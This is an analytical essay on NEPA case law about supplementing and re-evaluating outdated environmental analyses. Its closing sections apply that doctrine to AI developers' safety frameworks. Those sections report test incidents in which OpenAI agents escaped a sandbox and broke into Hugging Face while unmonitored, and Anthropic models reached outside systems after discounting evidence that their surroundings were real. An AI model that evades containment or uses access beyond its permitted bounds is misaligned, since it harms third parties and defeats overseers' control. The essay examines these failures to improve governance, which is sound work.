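The groups still did not get their injunction. During the lawsuit, the Forest Service had considered the new information in another report and reasonably concluded that it needed no supplement. The court saw no use in ordering a review that the agency had already done. It also held that the agency could decide whether to supplement without inviting public comment, because requiring comment would make that preliminary decision as burdensome as the supplement itself. So an agency can break the law by failing to review its analysis, then cure the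 violation after opponents sue. The duty has some value, because the lawsuit did force the Forest Service to do the review. But the timber sales went ahead on the same terms as if it had done the review on time.

The Corps lost a similar case in 1996, *Hughes River Watershed Conservancy v. Glickman*, which Smith and Kanatas recount. The Environmental Protection Agency warned that a planned dam in West Virginia would let zebra mussels, an invasive species, infest a river and wipe out its native mussels. The Corps answered that the infestation would happen anyway. A professor of fisheries disagreed, because the mussels spread mainly by boat and the river had little boating. A Corps biologist then phoned two colleagues, who thought that mussels might arrive in anglers' bait buckets, and the Corps essentially reprinted its earlier answer. The Fourth Circuit sent the matter back because it could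 not tell whether the colleagues were qualified and nobody had answered the professor's point about boats.

The professor argued that the infestation was avoidable, and the Corps could not settle that question by repeating its conclusion. The court required the Corps to respond to his argument but not to accept it. Smith and Kanatas think the court may have been mistaken, since further study of an unavoidable infestation would achieve little, but that reasoning assumes the point the professor disputed.

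The law is less clear about how hard an agency must search for new information. The Ninth Circuit describes a continuing duty to "gather and evaluate" it. Smith and Kanatas infer a narrower duty from *Hughes River*, where the court did not fault a second agency that had written the original impact statement but had never received the warnings about mussels. On their reading, an agency need only consider information that it comes across in its normal work or receives from others. The difference did not really matter in *Clearwater*, because the Forest Service had produced the crucial information itself.

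Courts have occasionally gone beyond the agency's process and held that the information plainly required a supplement. The Bureau of Land Management had written impact statements for its timber plans in western forests between 1979 and 1983. By 1987 there was a body of evidence that continued logging threatened the survival of the northern spotted owl. The bureau declined to supplement the statements and later argued that its forthcoming plans would deal with the problem. Those plans had been due in 1990 and were still unfinished, and the bureau wanted to keep logging in the meantime. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Babbitt* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that the bureau should have supplemented the statements.

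### When agencies win

These defeats are exceptions. In the quarter-century of appeals court decisions that Smith and Kanatas examined, most courts upheld the agency's refusal to supplement. Smith and Kanatas worked as lawyers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which defends such refusals, and they wrote partly to advise agencies on reducing their legal risk. They did not count wins and losses, so their review supports a general pattern but does not give a success rate. It covers only new information, not changes to projects.

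Agencies commonly won because they had already analysed something similar. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, opponents of new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia demanded a supplement. The D.C. Circuit refused to require one because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already studied severe accidents at Vogtle, and the opponents could not identify a specific environmental effect that it had missed. Courts also rejected claims that were too general. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, opponents of a railway project argued that a similar attack in Rochester, Minnesota, would make it hard to evacuate the city's medical facilities. The court accepted the agency's view that the increased threat was general and not specific to the railway. A shocking event, even one in the same industry, may therefore not require a supplement unless someone can show which part of the existing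 analysis it undermines.

Some courts also let an agency postpone the question to a later study. The Seventh Circuit allowed the Forest Service to leave the combined effects of three logging projects for the impact statement on the third. One judge dissented, arguing that the agency already knew enough about the third project to discuss it. Smith and Kanatas find such rulings the hardest to reconcile with *Marsh*, because the Supreme Court had asked what the agency had already considered, and here the agency said it would consider the matter later.

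The appeals courts also disagree about how to review an agency's decision not to write a supplement. The Second and Fourth Circuits ask first whether the agency took a hard look at the new information, and then whether its conclusion was arbitrary. Most of the others ask only about the conclusion, which favors the agency. Smith and Kanatas prefer the single question because courts also require a hard look in a full impact statement, and requiring the same scrutiny of every new claim could make the explanation for not writing a supplement nearly as long as a supplement. *Marsh* seems to support the two-step approach more directly, since the Court stated that the Corps owed a hard look "regardless of its eventual assessment" of the information. The burden is also manageable if the depth of the review depends on how serious the information is. Under either approach, agencies do best when they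 document their review, use experts with known qualifications and respond directly to the new claims.

### When the project changes

When the project itself changes, courts also compare the likely effects with those the agency has already studied, and the number of changes matters much less. The Eighth Circuit's *Arkansas Wildlife Federation v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2005) concerned the Corps's $319 million project to bring river water to rice farms whose groundwater was running out. The Corps had approved the plan in 2000, but in 2004 it proposed changes that included replacing many miles of canal with pipeline, widening one canal, and digging pits for soil to build levees. It studied the changes in an environmental assessment, a shorter analysis that an agency can use to find out whether it needs a full statement, and concluded that they were minor.

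Opponents listed at least six changes they considered substantial, including 82 fewer miles of canal and 113 more miles of pipeline. The court looked at their effects. Pipelines would damage less habitat than canals, and the pits would change the source of the soil but not the amount the Corps needed. The Corps had also reduced its use of natural streams in response to public criticism of the original plan. The overall environmental impact appeared positive, and the court held that a change that reduces harm is less likely to require a supplement than one that increases it. The court did not rule out that an improvement could require a supplement, and an agency may be wrong about whether its change is an improvement.

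The court distinguished an earlier case, *Dubois v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996), in which the First Circuit did require a supplement. In that case, the agency had adopted an alternative that first appeared in the final impact statement, so the public had no chance to comment on it. In the Arkansas case, the Corps had adjusted the design of an alternative it had already studied, and it had invited comments on the changes.

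An agency may also have to supplement its draft impact statement when it changes an alternative significantly but keeps its name. In New Mexico, the Bureau of Land Management analysed three plans for oil and gas development in a draft statement, then chose a fourth, which it called "Alternative A-modified". The trial court in *Richardson v. Bureau of Land Management* treated the significance of the modifications as crucial. On appeal, according to the summary in ELR's *New Mexico v. BLM* (2009), the Tenth Circuit held that the bureau had violated NEPA when it opened Otero Mesa, a large expanse of undisturbed desert grassland, partly because it had not supplemented its draft to analyse the modified plan. Moving the drilling could do much more damage to the grassland even if the total area disturbed stayed the same.

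### Plans that count as finished

All these cases assume that the agency still has a federal action to complete. It is easy to tell whether a dam is complete, but much harder to tell whether a management plan is, because the plan may guide decisions for decades. While the question was before the Supreme Court, Yost and Widman (2004) argued that many federal actions are ongoing, and that NEPA's duties must continue with them if the act is to serve its purpose.

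In 2004, the Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*. The Bureau of Land Management had approved land use plans for public land in Utah, and off-road vehicle use there had since increased. An environmental group argued that the increase was significant new information that the bureau had to take a hard look at. The Court held that the major federal action was the approval of the plan, which was already complete. The bureau would need a new analysis if it amended or revised the plan, but not merely because it kept managing land under it. Legal Planet's *The problem of stale NEPA reviews* (2013), whose author had a small role in the case on the losing side, concludes that the decision "significantly trimmed back" the duty to supplement.

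The group also tried to enforce the plan itself, in which the bureau had written that one area "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The Supreme Court held that this was a statement of priorities, and that a court could not order the bureau to carry it out without a clear indication that the bureau had meant to bind itself. The Court worried that if courts enforced such statements, agencies would write much vaguer plans and the public would know less about what they intended. An agency must still amend its plan before acting inconsistently with it. The public can therefore enforce a plan's limits more easily than its promises of future work.

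The D.C. Circuit's *Western Organization of Resource Councils v. Zinke* (2018) made the consequences clearer. In 1979 the Interior Department adopted a national programme for leasing federal coal, supported by a programme-wide impact statement. The statement described carbon dioxide as a "potential pollutant" and emphasised the uncertainty of its effects on the climate. The department supplemented the statement once, in 1985. In 2014 two environmental groups sued to require another supplement, citing tens of thousands of studies on climate change.

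The department did not dispute that its climate analysis was outdated, or that the new science was significant. It argued that no supplement was required because it had completed the relevant action when it adopted the programme in 1979, and the court agreed. The department was still issuing leases under the programme, but each lease was a separate action with its own analysis. The groups objected that this made NEPA a paperwork formality. The court called their argument for a new analysis compelling, but concluded it had no authority to order one.

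The groups also relied on the department's own promises. In 1979 it had committed to updating the analysis "when conditions change sufficiently", and had put specific update criteria in its regulations. The court thought these statements might once have been binding. But in 1982 the department had deleted the criteria, assuring critics that this made no difference because NEPA would require an update anyway. That assurance was wrong after *Norton*, but the court did not hold the department to it.

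The D.C. Circuit did suggest other ways to raise the issue. Opponents could petition the department for new regulations and ask a court to review a refusal. They could also challenge an individual lease if the department relied on the 1979 analysis to support it, since an agency generally cannot base a new decision on an outdated analysis. One of the three judges declined to join this part of the opinion because she thought the court should not advise parties on claims that were not before it. A challenge to one lease would address only that lease's effects, while the groups wanted the government to consider the programme as a whole. The department had begun such a review in 2016, but a new secretary cancelled it the following year.

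### The law since 2025

CEQ's regulation, which courts quoted in nearly all these cases, no longer exists. In November 2024 a panel of the D.C. Circuit concluded that CEQ never had authority to issue binding rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order CEQ had relied on. CEQ withdrew its NEPA regulations that April and made the withdrawal final in January 2026.

No single text binds all agencies any longer. Each follows its own procedures, so anyone who wants a supplement has to begin with those of the agency in question. Many of the largest agencies, including the Interior, Agriculture and Energy departments and the Corps, issued new procedures in the middle of 2025. Interior moved most of its procedures out of regulations and into a handbook, which it can change more easily. CEQ had advised agencies to start from the version of its regulations that it adopted in 2020.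 That version kept both grounds for a supplement, changed projects and new information, but applied them only if a major federal action remained to occur. Agencies that followed this advice have written the limit from *Norton* into their own rules.

The duty to supplement probably survives without the regulations. In *Marsh*, the Supreme Court derived it from the purpose of NEPA and cited the regulations as further support. An agency could argue that the duty is now weaker, because in *Norton* the Court described *Marsh* as interpreting the statute "in light of" the regulation. That argument might be stronger for changes to a project, since *Marsh* was about new information. But redesigning a project without updating the published analysis defeats NEPA's purpose at least as much as ignoring a new study does.

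The Supreme Court has also made NEPA cases harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not properly studying the effects of the additional drilling and refining the line might bring. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, holding that the regulator did not have to analyse the effects of separate projects. It told courts to defer substantially to agencies on how widely and deeply to study a project's effects. It added that a flawed impact statement does not necessarily invalidate an approval if there is no reason to think the agency would have decided differently.

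*Seven County* was about an original impact statement and did not overrule *Marsh*, but its reasoning will probably apply to supplements too. New information about the effects of other people's projects should be less likely to require a supplement, and a brief review with sensible reasons should be more likely to survive a legal challenge. Even a plaintiff who proves a violation may find it harder to stop the project, which was already difficult after *Clearwater*. The strongest remaining claims are probably those against an agency that knew of important information and has no record of considering it, because a court cannot defer to a judgment the agency never made.

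## When an analysis is too old to rely on

Opponents can also attack an old analysis by challenging a new decision that relies on it, as the court in *Zinke* suggested they might do with coal leases. In such a staleness claim, they argue that the data were already too old to support the decision when the agency made it. A supplementation claim instead requires something new to have come up since the agency finished its analysis.

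Suppose an agency approves a road in 2020 using a bird survey from 2005. Opponents can ask for a supplement if owls settle along the route in 2022. They can also claim that the survey was stale if the agency never checked in 2020 whether it was still accurate, even if nothing has changed since the approval. One appeals court made the same distinction in an opinion available on the legal database Justia. Judges normally ask whether a statement was adequate based on the information the agency had at the time, and treat later changes as a separate legal question.

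*Norton* blocks many supplementation claims because the agency has already completed its action, but a staleness claim always challenges a new decision.

### Trout, grouse and a railway

The Ninth Circuit's *The Lands Council v. Bradley Powell* (2005) concerned a plan to repair streams in the Idaho Panhandle National Forest that decades of logging had damaged. The Forest Service meant to pay for the repairs by logging another 1,408 acres. It had to predict how the logging would affect westslope cutthroat trout, but its last survey of the trout's habitat was thirteen years old. The agency defended itself by citing fish counts from 1993, 1994, 1996 and 1997.

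The court called reliance on these counts "suspect" because they were at least six years old. The larger problem was that old counts of trout could not show whether the habitat had improved or deteriorated in thirteen years, which was what the court wanted to know. It held that the habitat data were "too outdated to carry the weight assigned to it", but added that it did not expect all of an agency's data to be immediate. On this reasoning, the same habitat data might have been acceptable as background, but were inadequate here because the whole prediction for the trout depended on them.

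The 1997 count was only about five years old when the Forest Service approved the project in February 2002, but the court seems to have measured its age up to the lawsuit instead. Later judges have cited *Powell* as a case about six-year-old data, which makes the ruling sound stricter than it was.

*Powell* also involved a timber database that was about fifteen years old and had inaccurate figures for the forest canopy. The Forest Service had used it to meet its wildlife duties under a separate forestry statute. The agency had also done newer field surveys, but the court found that they measured different variables and so could not make up for the database's faults. New data therefore help only if they replace the outdated part.

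The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In the Ninth Circuit's *Northern Plains Resource v. Tongue River RR* (2012), opponents challenged the last section of a 130-mile coal railway in Montana. The Board had approved it in 2007 using aerial surveys of wildlife and plants from 1985, 1992 and 1997, so even the newest was ten years old.

The Board argued, without citing a study, that the land was substantially the same as before. The court pointed out that unchanged land would not prove that the animal populations were unchanged. The Board had also tried to update its data, but its 2004 helicopter surveys covered only prairie dogs and bald eagles. Its staff had made a 2003 site visit from public roads, although much of the line would cross private land far from any road.

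For many species, the Board planned to do the missing surveys after approval, as part of its measures to limit the harm. It admitted, for instance, that it did not know where sage grouse gathered to breed along part of the route. The court held that the Board should have done the surveys before approval. Later surveys might help the Board reduce the damage, but they could not help it decide whether to approve the line, and the public could not comment on data that did not yet exist. The Board blamed rough terrain and private property, but it had no evidence that it had asked any landowner for access and did not explain why the terrain would be easier after approval.

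The court objected to the method as well as the age of the data. It doubted that anyone could count fish in a river or identify rare plants from an aircraft, and a more recent aerial survey would have had the same defect. A court that is already unhappy with an agency's methods may readily add that the data are stale, so these cases are weaker evidence of a rule about age than their language suggests.

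In the same case, the court accepted another set of old figures because the Board had checked for changes. For the later sections of the railway, the Board had reused its original study of coal production at the Ashland mines, which was many years old, but each time it had checked whether production was likely to increase and found no material change.

### A strategy less than two years old

The evidence in the third case was much newer. In May 1990 a committee of federal scientists proposed a strategy to save the northern spotted owl by protecting large blocks of old-growth forest. The Forest Service adopted the strategy about twenty months later, in an impact statement of January 1992. *Changing the Management of Public Land Forests* (Hungerford, 1994) traces the litigation that followed, which ended in *Seattle Audubon Society v. Espy* (1993).

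By the time the Forest Service finished its statement, newer research had found that the owl population was declining at a substantial and accelerating rate. One expert seriously questioned whether the strategy was adequate in light of this, and suggested that cutting more of the remaining habitat might risk at least local extinctions. A Forest Service employee wrote in an internal reassessment that the findings cast doubt on the agency's rating of the owl's chances of survival. The Ninth Circuit held that the agency could not ignore reputable criticism of the strategy just because scientists had once considered it a model. The agency had to examine the new findings and explain why it was not using them.

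The strategy also depended on other agencies. The Forest Service had conceded in its statement that its assessment would no longer be accurate if the Bureau of Land Management did not adopt the strategy, or if a special federal committee exempted owl habitat from the Endangered Species Act. The bureau declined to adopt the strategy in full, and the committee exempted thirteen of the bureau's timber sales in May 1992. Because the exemptions came after the statement was finished, they would normally belong in a supplementation claim. The court dealt with them alongside the older research, and Hungerford treats the whole case as one about supplements, but the judges in *Powell* cited it as a case about "stale scientific evidence". Staleness and supplementation claims overlap when an agency takes a long time to decide and learns things before it does.

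### Old data that survived

In *Plains Resource Council v. U.S. Bureau of Land Management* (2018), the Ninth Circuit upheld the use of data much older than any in *Espy*. The bureau had supported a mining lease partly with analysis from a 1990 impact statement. The opponents challenged the data only for their age, and the court held that age "without more" does not settle whether data are reliable. It quoted Chief Judge Sentelle (2010) of the D.C. Circuit, who wrote in a case about gas drilling in Wyoming that NEPA does not confine agencies to analyses "still on the scientific cutting edge".

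An agency may even leave out recent data. The Ninth Circuit (2016) upheld an assessment of how a federal power agency would operate a lake in winter, although the agency had not considered recent wildlife surveys. The main danger to wildlife was that erosion would destroy habitat around the shore, and the agency had studied erosion properly. *Powell* was nearly the reverse, because the Forest Service had the animal counts but lacked the habitat data.

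Agencies also fare well in court when they check an old forecast against newer data. Opponents of a Federal Aviation Administration plan complained that the agency had overestimated future air traffic, especially at Newark, and had not corrected its baseline. The agency itself had found that its forecast of 2006 traffic there was off by 14 percent. The D.C. Circuit (2009) was satisfied because the agency had started from the best information available and then tested its models' assumptions against newer figures. The agency did not have to redo its analysis each time a figure changed.

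The courts are less consistent about which side must prove whether conditions have changed. The Board lost *Northern Plains* because it could not show that conditions had stayed the same, while the opponents in the 2018 case lost because they could not show that anything had changed. The 2018 ruling was a short memorandum that does not bind later panels, but its approach fits better with *Seven County*. The D.C. Circuit (2026) stressed that *Seven County* leaves judges a modest role. Opponents who can show only that a survey is old will probably find it harder to win than they did in 2005.

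### Rules that use the calendar

Agencies and Congress have also tried to deal with old analyses by setting dates. In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality advised agencies, as a rule of thumb, to re-examine carefully any impact statement more than five years old if they had not yet carried out the project or if the statement covered a continuing programme. The agency was supposed to decide whether the statement needed a supplement, but the statement did not lapse at five years. The guidance was never binding, and the regulation it explained no longer exists, so an agency would follow it today only out of habit or caution.

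Congress added a five-year rule to NEPA in 2023. It applies to programmatic reviews, the broad studies of a whole plan or programme that agencies later rely on when they approve individual projects. For the first five years, an agency may rely on such a review without re-evaluating it, unless there are substantial new circumstances or information about how serious the harm will be. After that, it may rely on the review only if it first re-evaluates the analysis and its assumptions to make sure they remain valid. The rule still applies even though CEQ withdrew its regulations, because it is in the statute. An agency that wanted to support a coal lease with the 1979 study from *Zinke* would now seem to need that re-evaluation first.

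The rule may become more important because Congress also limited the length of environmental reviews in the same year. As the D.C. Circuit notes, an impact statement may no longer exceed 150 pages, or an environmental assessment 75, except in extraordinary circumstances. An agency short of pages has a good reason to refer to an earlier study instead of writing a new one.

Highway projects have a shorter interval. If a project's sponsor has taken no major step within three years of the final impact statement or the last major federal approval, the Federal Highway Administration requires a written re-evaluation before it grants any further approval. Major steps include getting permission for the final design or for buying a significant part of the land. A similar check applies if three years pass between the draft and final statements. These rules are in the Transportation Department's regulations,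 so they did not disappear with CEQ's. The department revised its environmental procedures in 2025, so sponsors need to check the current wording.

The three-year period restarts with each major approval, so a highway project that keeps receiving approvals may never reach the deadline, even if its traffic forecasts are ten years old. The highway agency partly addresses this by expecting sponsors to consult it before each major approval about whether the old document is still valid.

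### What an internal report can settle

A re-evaluation usually produces a short internal document. In *Clearwater*, the Ninth Circuit let the Forest Service use one such document, a "supplemental information report" written without public comment, to conclude that new information was not significant. The next day, 17 August 2000, two of the same judges took part in a ruling that limited what agencies may decide in such reports.

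*Idaho Sporting Congress v. Alexander* concerned timber sales in Idaho's Payette National Forest. After a court found the environmental impact statement for one sale inadequate, the Forest Service settled a dispute over several others by agreeing to write information reports on them. The environmental group kept the right to sue again and did so after reading the reports. The trial judge refused to stop the logging.

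The Ninth Circuit reversed. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Selected NEPA Cases in 2000*, the court held that an agency may use an information report to find out whether new information is significant. Once the agency knows the information is significant, it must write a proper supplement that the public can comment on. The Forest Service already knew that its information was significant, so the reports came too late to be of use. Logging had begun. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Idaho Sporting Congress v. Alexander* (2000) notes the court's view that old forest would take hundreds of years to grow back, and that this harm outweighed the financial cost of delay.

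The court also objected that the Forest Service had written the reports in response to litigation and without public comment. Both were equally true in *Clearwater*, so the difference between the cases is the agency's conclusion. An agency therefore has an incentive to find information insignificant, because it can then settle the matter internally rather than having to open it to the public. Courts can correct an unreasonable finding only if someone sues and the agency's record reveals the problem.

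A later memorandum is also of limited use when the original analysis was inadequate. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the Forest Service should have included the information at issue in *Alexander* in its original documents. The agency had approved the sales without it, and a later memorandum could not change that.

### An expiry date or a test of assumptions

The cases and the calendar rules suggest two ways to decide when an analysis is too old. One is to set a fixed expiry date, after which nobody may rely on it. The other is to list the analysis's assumptions and check whether they are still true.

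An expiry date is easy to enforce because anyone can check a document's date, leaving the agency nothing to dispute. But it also excludes sound work. A strict five-year limit would have ruled out the 1990 mining data and the Ashland coal figures, although nobody had shown anything wrong with either. An expiry date also makes recent work look safer than it is. Under the same limit, the owl strategy in *Espy* would have had more than three years left before it expired.

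A test of assumptions gives the right answer in all three cases. The Forest Service had written down two of the conditions under which its owl analysis would fail, so checking them took little more than reading the news. Courts already use a similar test to decide when a statement needs a supplement. Smith and Kanatas found that courts seldom consider new information significant if it leaves the statement's important assumptions intact.

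This test tends to err in the other direction, by letting an agency rely on an analysis for too long. The agency usually applies the test first, and if it wants to proceed, it can easily persuade itself that nothing has changed, as the Board did in Montana. The agency may also never check an assumption that nobody wrote down. Gradual change is especially easy to miss, because no single year's change seems to warrant a new study.

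The 2023 rule combines the two designs. It sets a date by which the agency must decide whether an analysis is still reliable, and the agency decides by checking whether the assumptions behind it still hold. California's yearly review of AI frameworks has only the date. Even the combined design depends on how the agency does the checking. The Board's staff went back to the railway route in 2003 but never left the public roads, and a rule that required only a periodic re-evaluation might have counted that visit.

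## Applying the supplementation test to AI safety frameworks

NEPA does not bind AI developers, so its case law can guide them only by analogy. The analogy rests on three claims about safety frameworks, which together support a conclusion about what developers should do:

1. A framework rests on factual assumptions about what models can do, how well safeguards work and who might cause harm.
2. When an important assumption fails, the framework stops being a sound basis for the developer's decisions and gives readers a false picture of how it manages risk.
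3. The developer goes on training and releasing models under the framework.
4. The developer should therefore re-examine the framework when new information casts doubt on an important assumption, record its reasons, and revise the framework if the information is significant.

### Are frameworks like impact statements?

A sceptic could object that an impact statement is a set of predictions, whereas a framework is a policy. New evidence could refute the Corps's prediction of how cloudy a river would become, but it could not refute a rule against releasing dangerous models without safeguards, because such a rule contains no predictions.

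But developers do put predictions into their frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains several, any of which could turn out to be wrong. The company moved nuclear weapons out of the categories it tracks most closely, partly because building one takes classified knowledge and fissile material. It listed "containerization" (running a model in a closed software environment) among the measures that could stop a misaligned model from causing harm. It also wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

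OpenAI writes down some of its assumptions in advance. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document it wrote for SB 53 and the EU Code, it documents why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions "under which the justification may no longer hold".

A framework can remain useful after one of its assumptions fails, because developers design frameworks to absorb some surprises. In August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, then an unreleased model, on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. The model scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company worried that the test material had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The Preparedness Framework doesn't name ExploitBench, so OpenAI could replace the test without revising the framework. This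 matches the step in *Marsh* of checking whether the agency has already considered the effect. A failed assumption is a reason to revise a framework only if the framework's own procedures can't correct it. The drawback is that a framework consisting entirely of procedures would never become outdated, even though it would tell readers very little.

A developer might also borrow the government's argument from *Norton* and say that its framework was complete once adopted, just as the land use plan was complete once the bureau had approved it. This argument seems weaker for frameworks. NEPA requires an analysis of a particular action, so the duty ends with the action, whereas SB 53 requires the developer to keep complying with its framework and to summarise its assessments under that framework each time it releases a new frontier model. Each release is a new decision that relies on the old document,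 much as a coal lease might rely on the 1979 programme study.

### Good advice or a legal duty

California law does not clearly require developers to follow the supplementation test's conclusion. The Supreme Court inferred the duty to supplement from NEPA's purpose of preventing uninformed action, and *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has a partly similar purpose. The Legislature declared in the bill that mandatory reporting was needed to provide "timely and accurate information", and an obsolete framework does not provide such information. But the Legislature also addressed revision by requiring a yearly review and updates "as appropriate". A court has less room to infer a stricter duty when the statute already covers the subject. It could more plausibly hold that an update is "appropriate" when the developer knows of significant new information at its yearly review.

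The Corps won *Marsh* largely because it could show the judges a written report on the disputed evidence. Federal agencies keep an administrative record of the material behind a decision, and courts review that record. A company has no such record unless it makes one, and outsiders have no general right to sue for it. The Court's deference is also hard to transfer to developers, because it deferred to the Corps' experts on condition that judges first read the record and satisfied themselves that the agency had reasons. A regulator that defers to a developer without seeing its reasons is relying on trust alone. Recording the reasons is therefore more important for developers than for agencies.

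The Court also warned against endless updating, which is a greater risk for AI developers than for dam builders. OpenAI, for example, released its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February 2026 and designated another as Critical in September. The Court applied a "rule of reason", under which the need for a supplement depends on how much the new information matters to the decision still pending. A higher benchmark score will seldom change how a company decides on releases, but evidence that its test environments are insecure could change how it runs every test. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, describes a similar dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait.

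Compulsory revision could also weaken frameworks, since every new version gives developers a chance to loosen the text. A NEPA supplement adds analysis to a statement that stays in place, whereas a new version of a framework replaces the old one, including its commitments. A rule could prevent some of this weakening by letting developers respond to new facts with a dated addendum and requiring them to justify separately any change to a commitment.

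Finally, developers may respond to a strict duty by writing down fewer assumptions, as the Court in *Norton* expected agencies to write vaguer plans. OpenAI's two documents suggest this worry is realistic. In the voluntary Preparedness Framework, the company commits to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, its designated framework for SB 53, it describes the same level of cybersecurity capability in the same words but does not mention halting, and writes only that a model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable. The difference may have other causes, since OpenAI wrote the second document to meet baseline legal requirements. The EU Code limits the problem by requiring signatories to include certain contents in their frameworks.

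### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and the company did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

One assumption that failed was that the test environment would contain the agents. OpenAI had written in its Frontier Governance Framework that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in closed environments with limited outward network access. Another was that tests were less dangerous than training or everyday internal use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor all other runs in which models used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety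 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped.

The Preparedness Framework had a similar gap. For models with High cybersecurity capability, it required safeguards against misaligned behaviour only for "large-scale internal deployment", which does not obviously include a test. Safeguards against malicious users would not have helped much because, by OpenAI's account, the models were pursuing the goal of the benchmark (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

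Under the *Marsh* test, OpenAI still had decisions to make because it was still training and testing models, and the information was clearly new. Its best defence would be that it had already considered the danger. In the 2025 framework, it had warned that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track all other risks. But the warning applied to models that also had long-range autonomy, an ability OpenAI was still only researching, and the framework did not specifically require tests. OpenAI has also concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, its rules for releases may not need to change, but it still needs to review the framework and revise its rules for research and testing.

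Anthropic's case is a closer call. Between July and September, the company disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A configuration error might justify only a review, in which the company corrects the setting and records why its framework can stay the same. But Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. If its framework relies on models to respect the limits of a test, that finding probably requires a revision.

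SB 53 did not require either company to re-examine its framework before the next yearly review unless the framework itself required it. OpenAI's framework goes a little further than the statute, because its legal department considers "other incidents affecting the industry" when deciding on framework assessments. California could perhaps ask OpenAI to show that it had considered this incident, but could hardly dictate the result. The EU Code's event trigger would probably have required an early assessment, because both companies would have struggled to argue that these incidents had no bearing on their frameworks.

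OpenAI changed its practices faster than its framework. It stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August the company promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of the April 2025 version. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains models during research, monitors them and responds to incidents. The explanation is useful to readers, but a company can abandon a practice it has only described more easily than a commitment in its framework.

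Anthropic updated its two documents in July, before its first disclosure on 30 July, so the updates are not evidence that it revised either one in response.

According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has also asked for SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. These changes would make developers more likely to notice a break-in promptly but, as described, would not require them to reconsider their frameworks afterwards.

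### A model that outruns the defined safeguards

The second case also comes from OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework sets out detailed safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

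The gap mattered sixteen months later, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the others continue. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it formally designated Astra as Critical and announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release.

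Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what "specified" means. If a company can specify a standard internally and then continue any work that meets it, OpenAI probably complied. If it has to put the standard in the framework first, development should have stopped completely until it did. The text supports either reading. It is also unclear whether the duty to halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical, or only when it made the designation. OpenAI notes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

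It is much clearer that an assumption failed, because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical and had not done so. A court that followed *Norton* might not enforce that expectation, but the framework still needs revising under the supplementation test because it leaves undefined the safeguards that OpenAI's next decisions depend on.

Readers need the revision too. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision suggests that the company was applying a real standard, but a reader looking for it in the April 2025 framework would have found examples of safeguards only for High models.

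SB 53 would not require OpenAI to add Critical safeguards before its yearly review. The act requires a framework to describe the developer's thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", but it does not require a level above the one current models have reached. If OpenAI did add Critical safeguards to its statutory framework and the change was material, the 30-day publication rule would apply.

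The EU Code is stricter here, because it requires a risk tier that the model has not yet reached. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the description of the third matches the Critical threshold word for word. Astra therefore reached the top tier when OpenAI designated it Critical, and the company needed to add a fourth. The published version is a summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for the EU, so the full version may already contain a higher tier.

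### A rival's release

Suppose a rival of OpenAI releases a model that can help novices make known biological weapons, with much weaker safeguards than OpenAI's. OpenAI's safeguards still work, but the assumption that people can't get similar help elsewhere no longer holds, so the safeguards prevent less harm.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released such a system. It must assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. But the rival's release does not affect OpenAI's threshold for High, because OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021.

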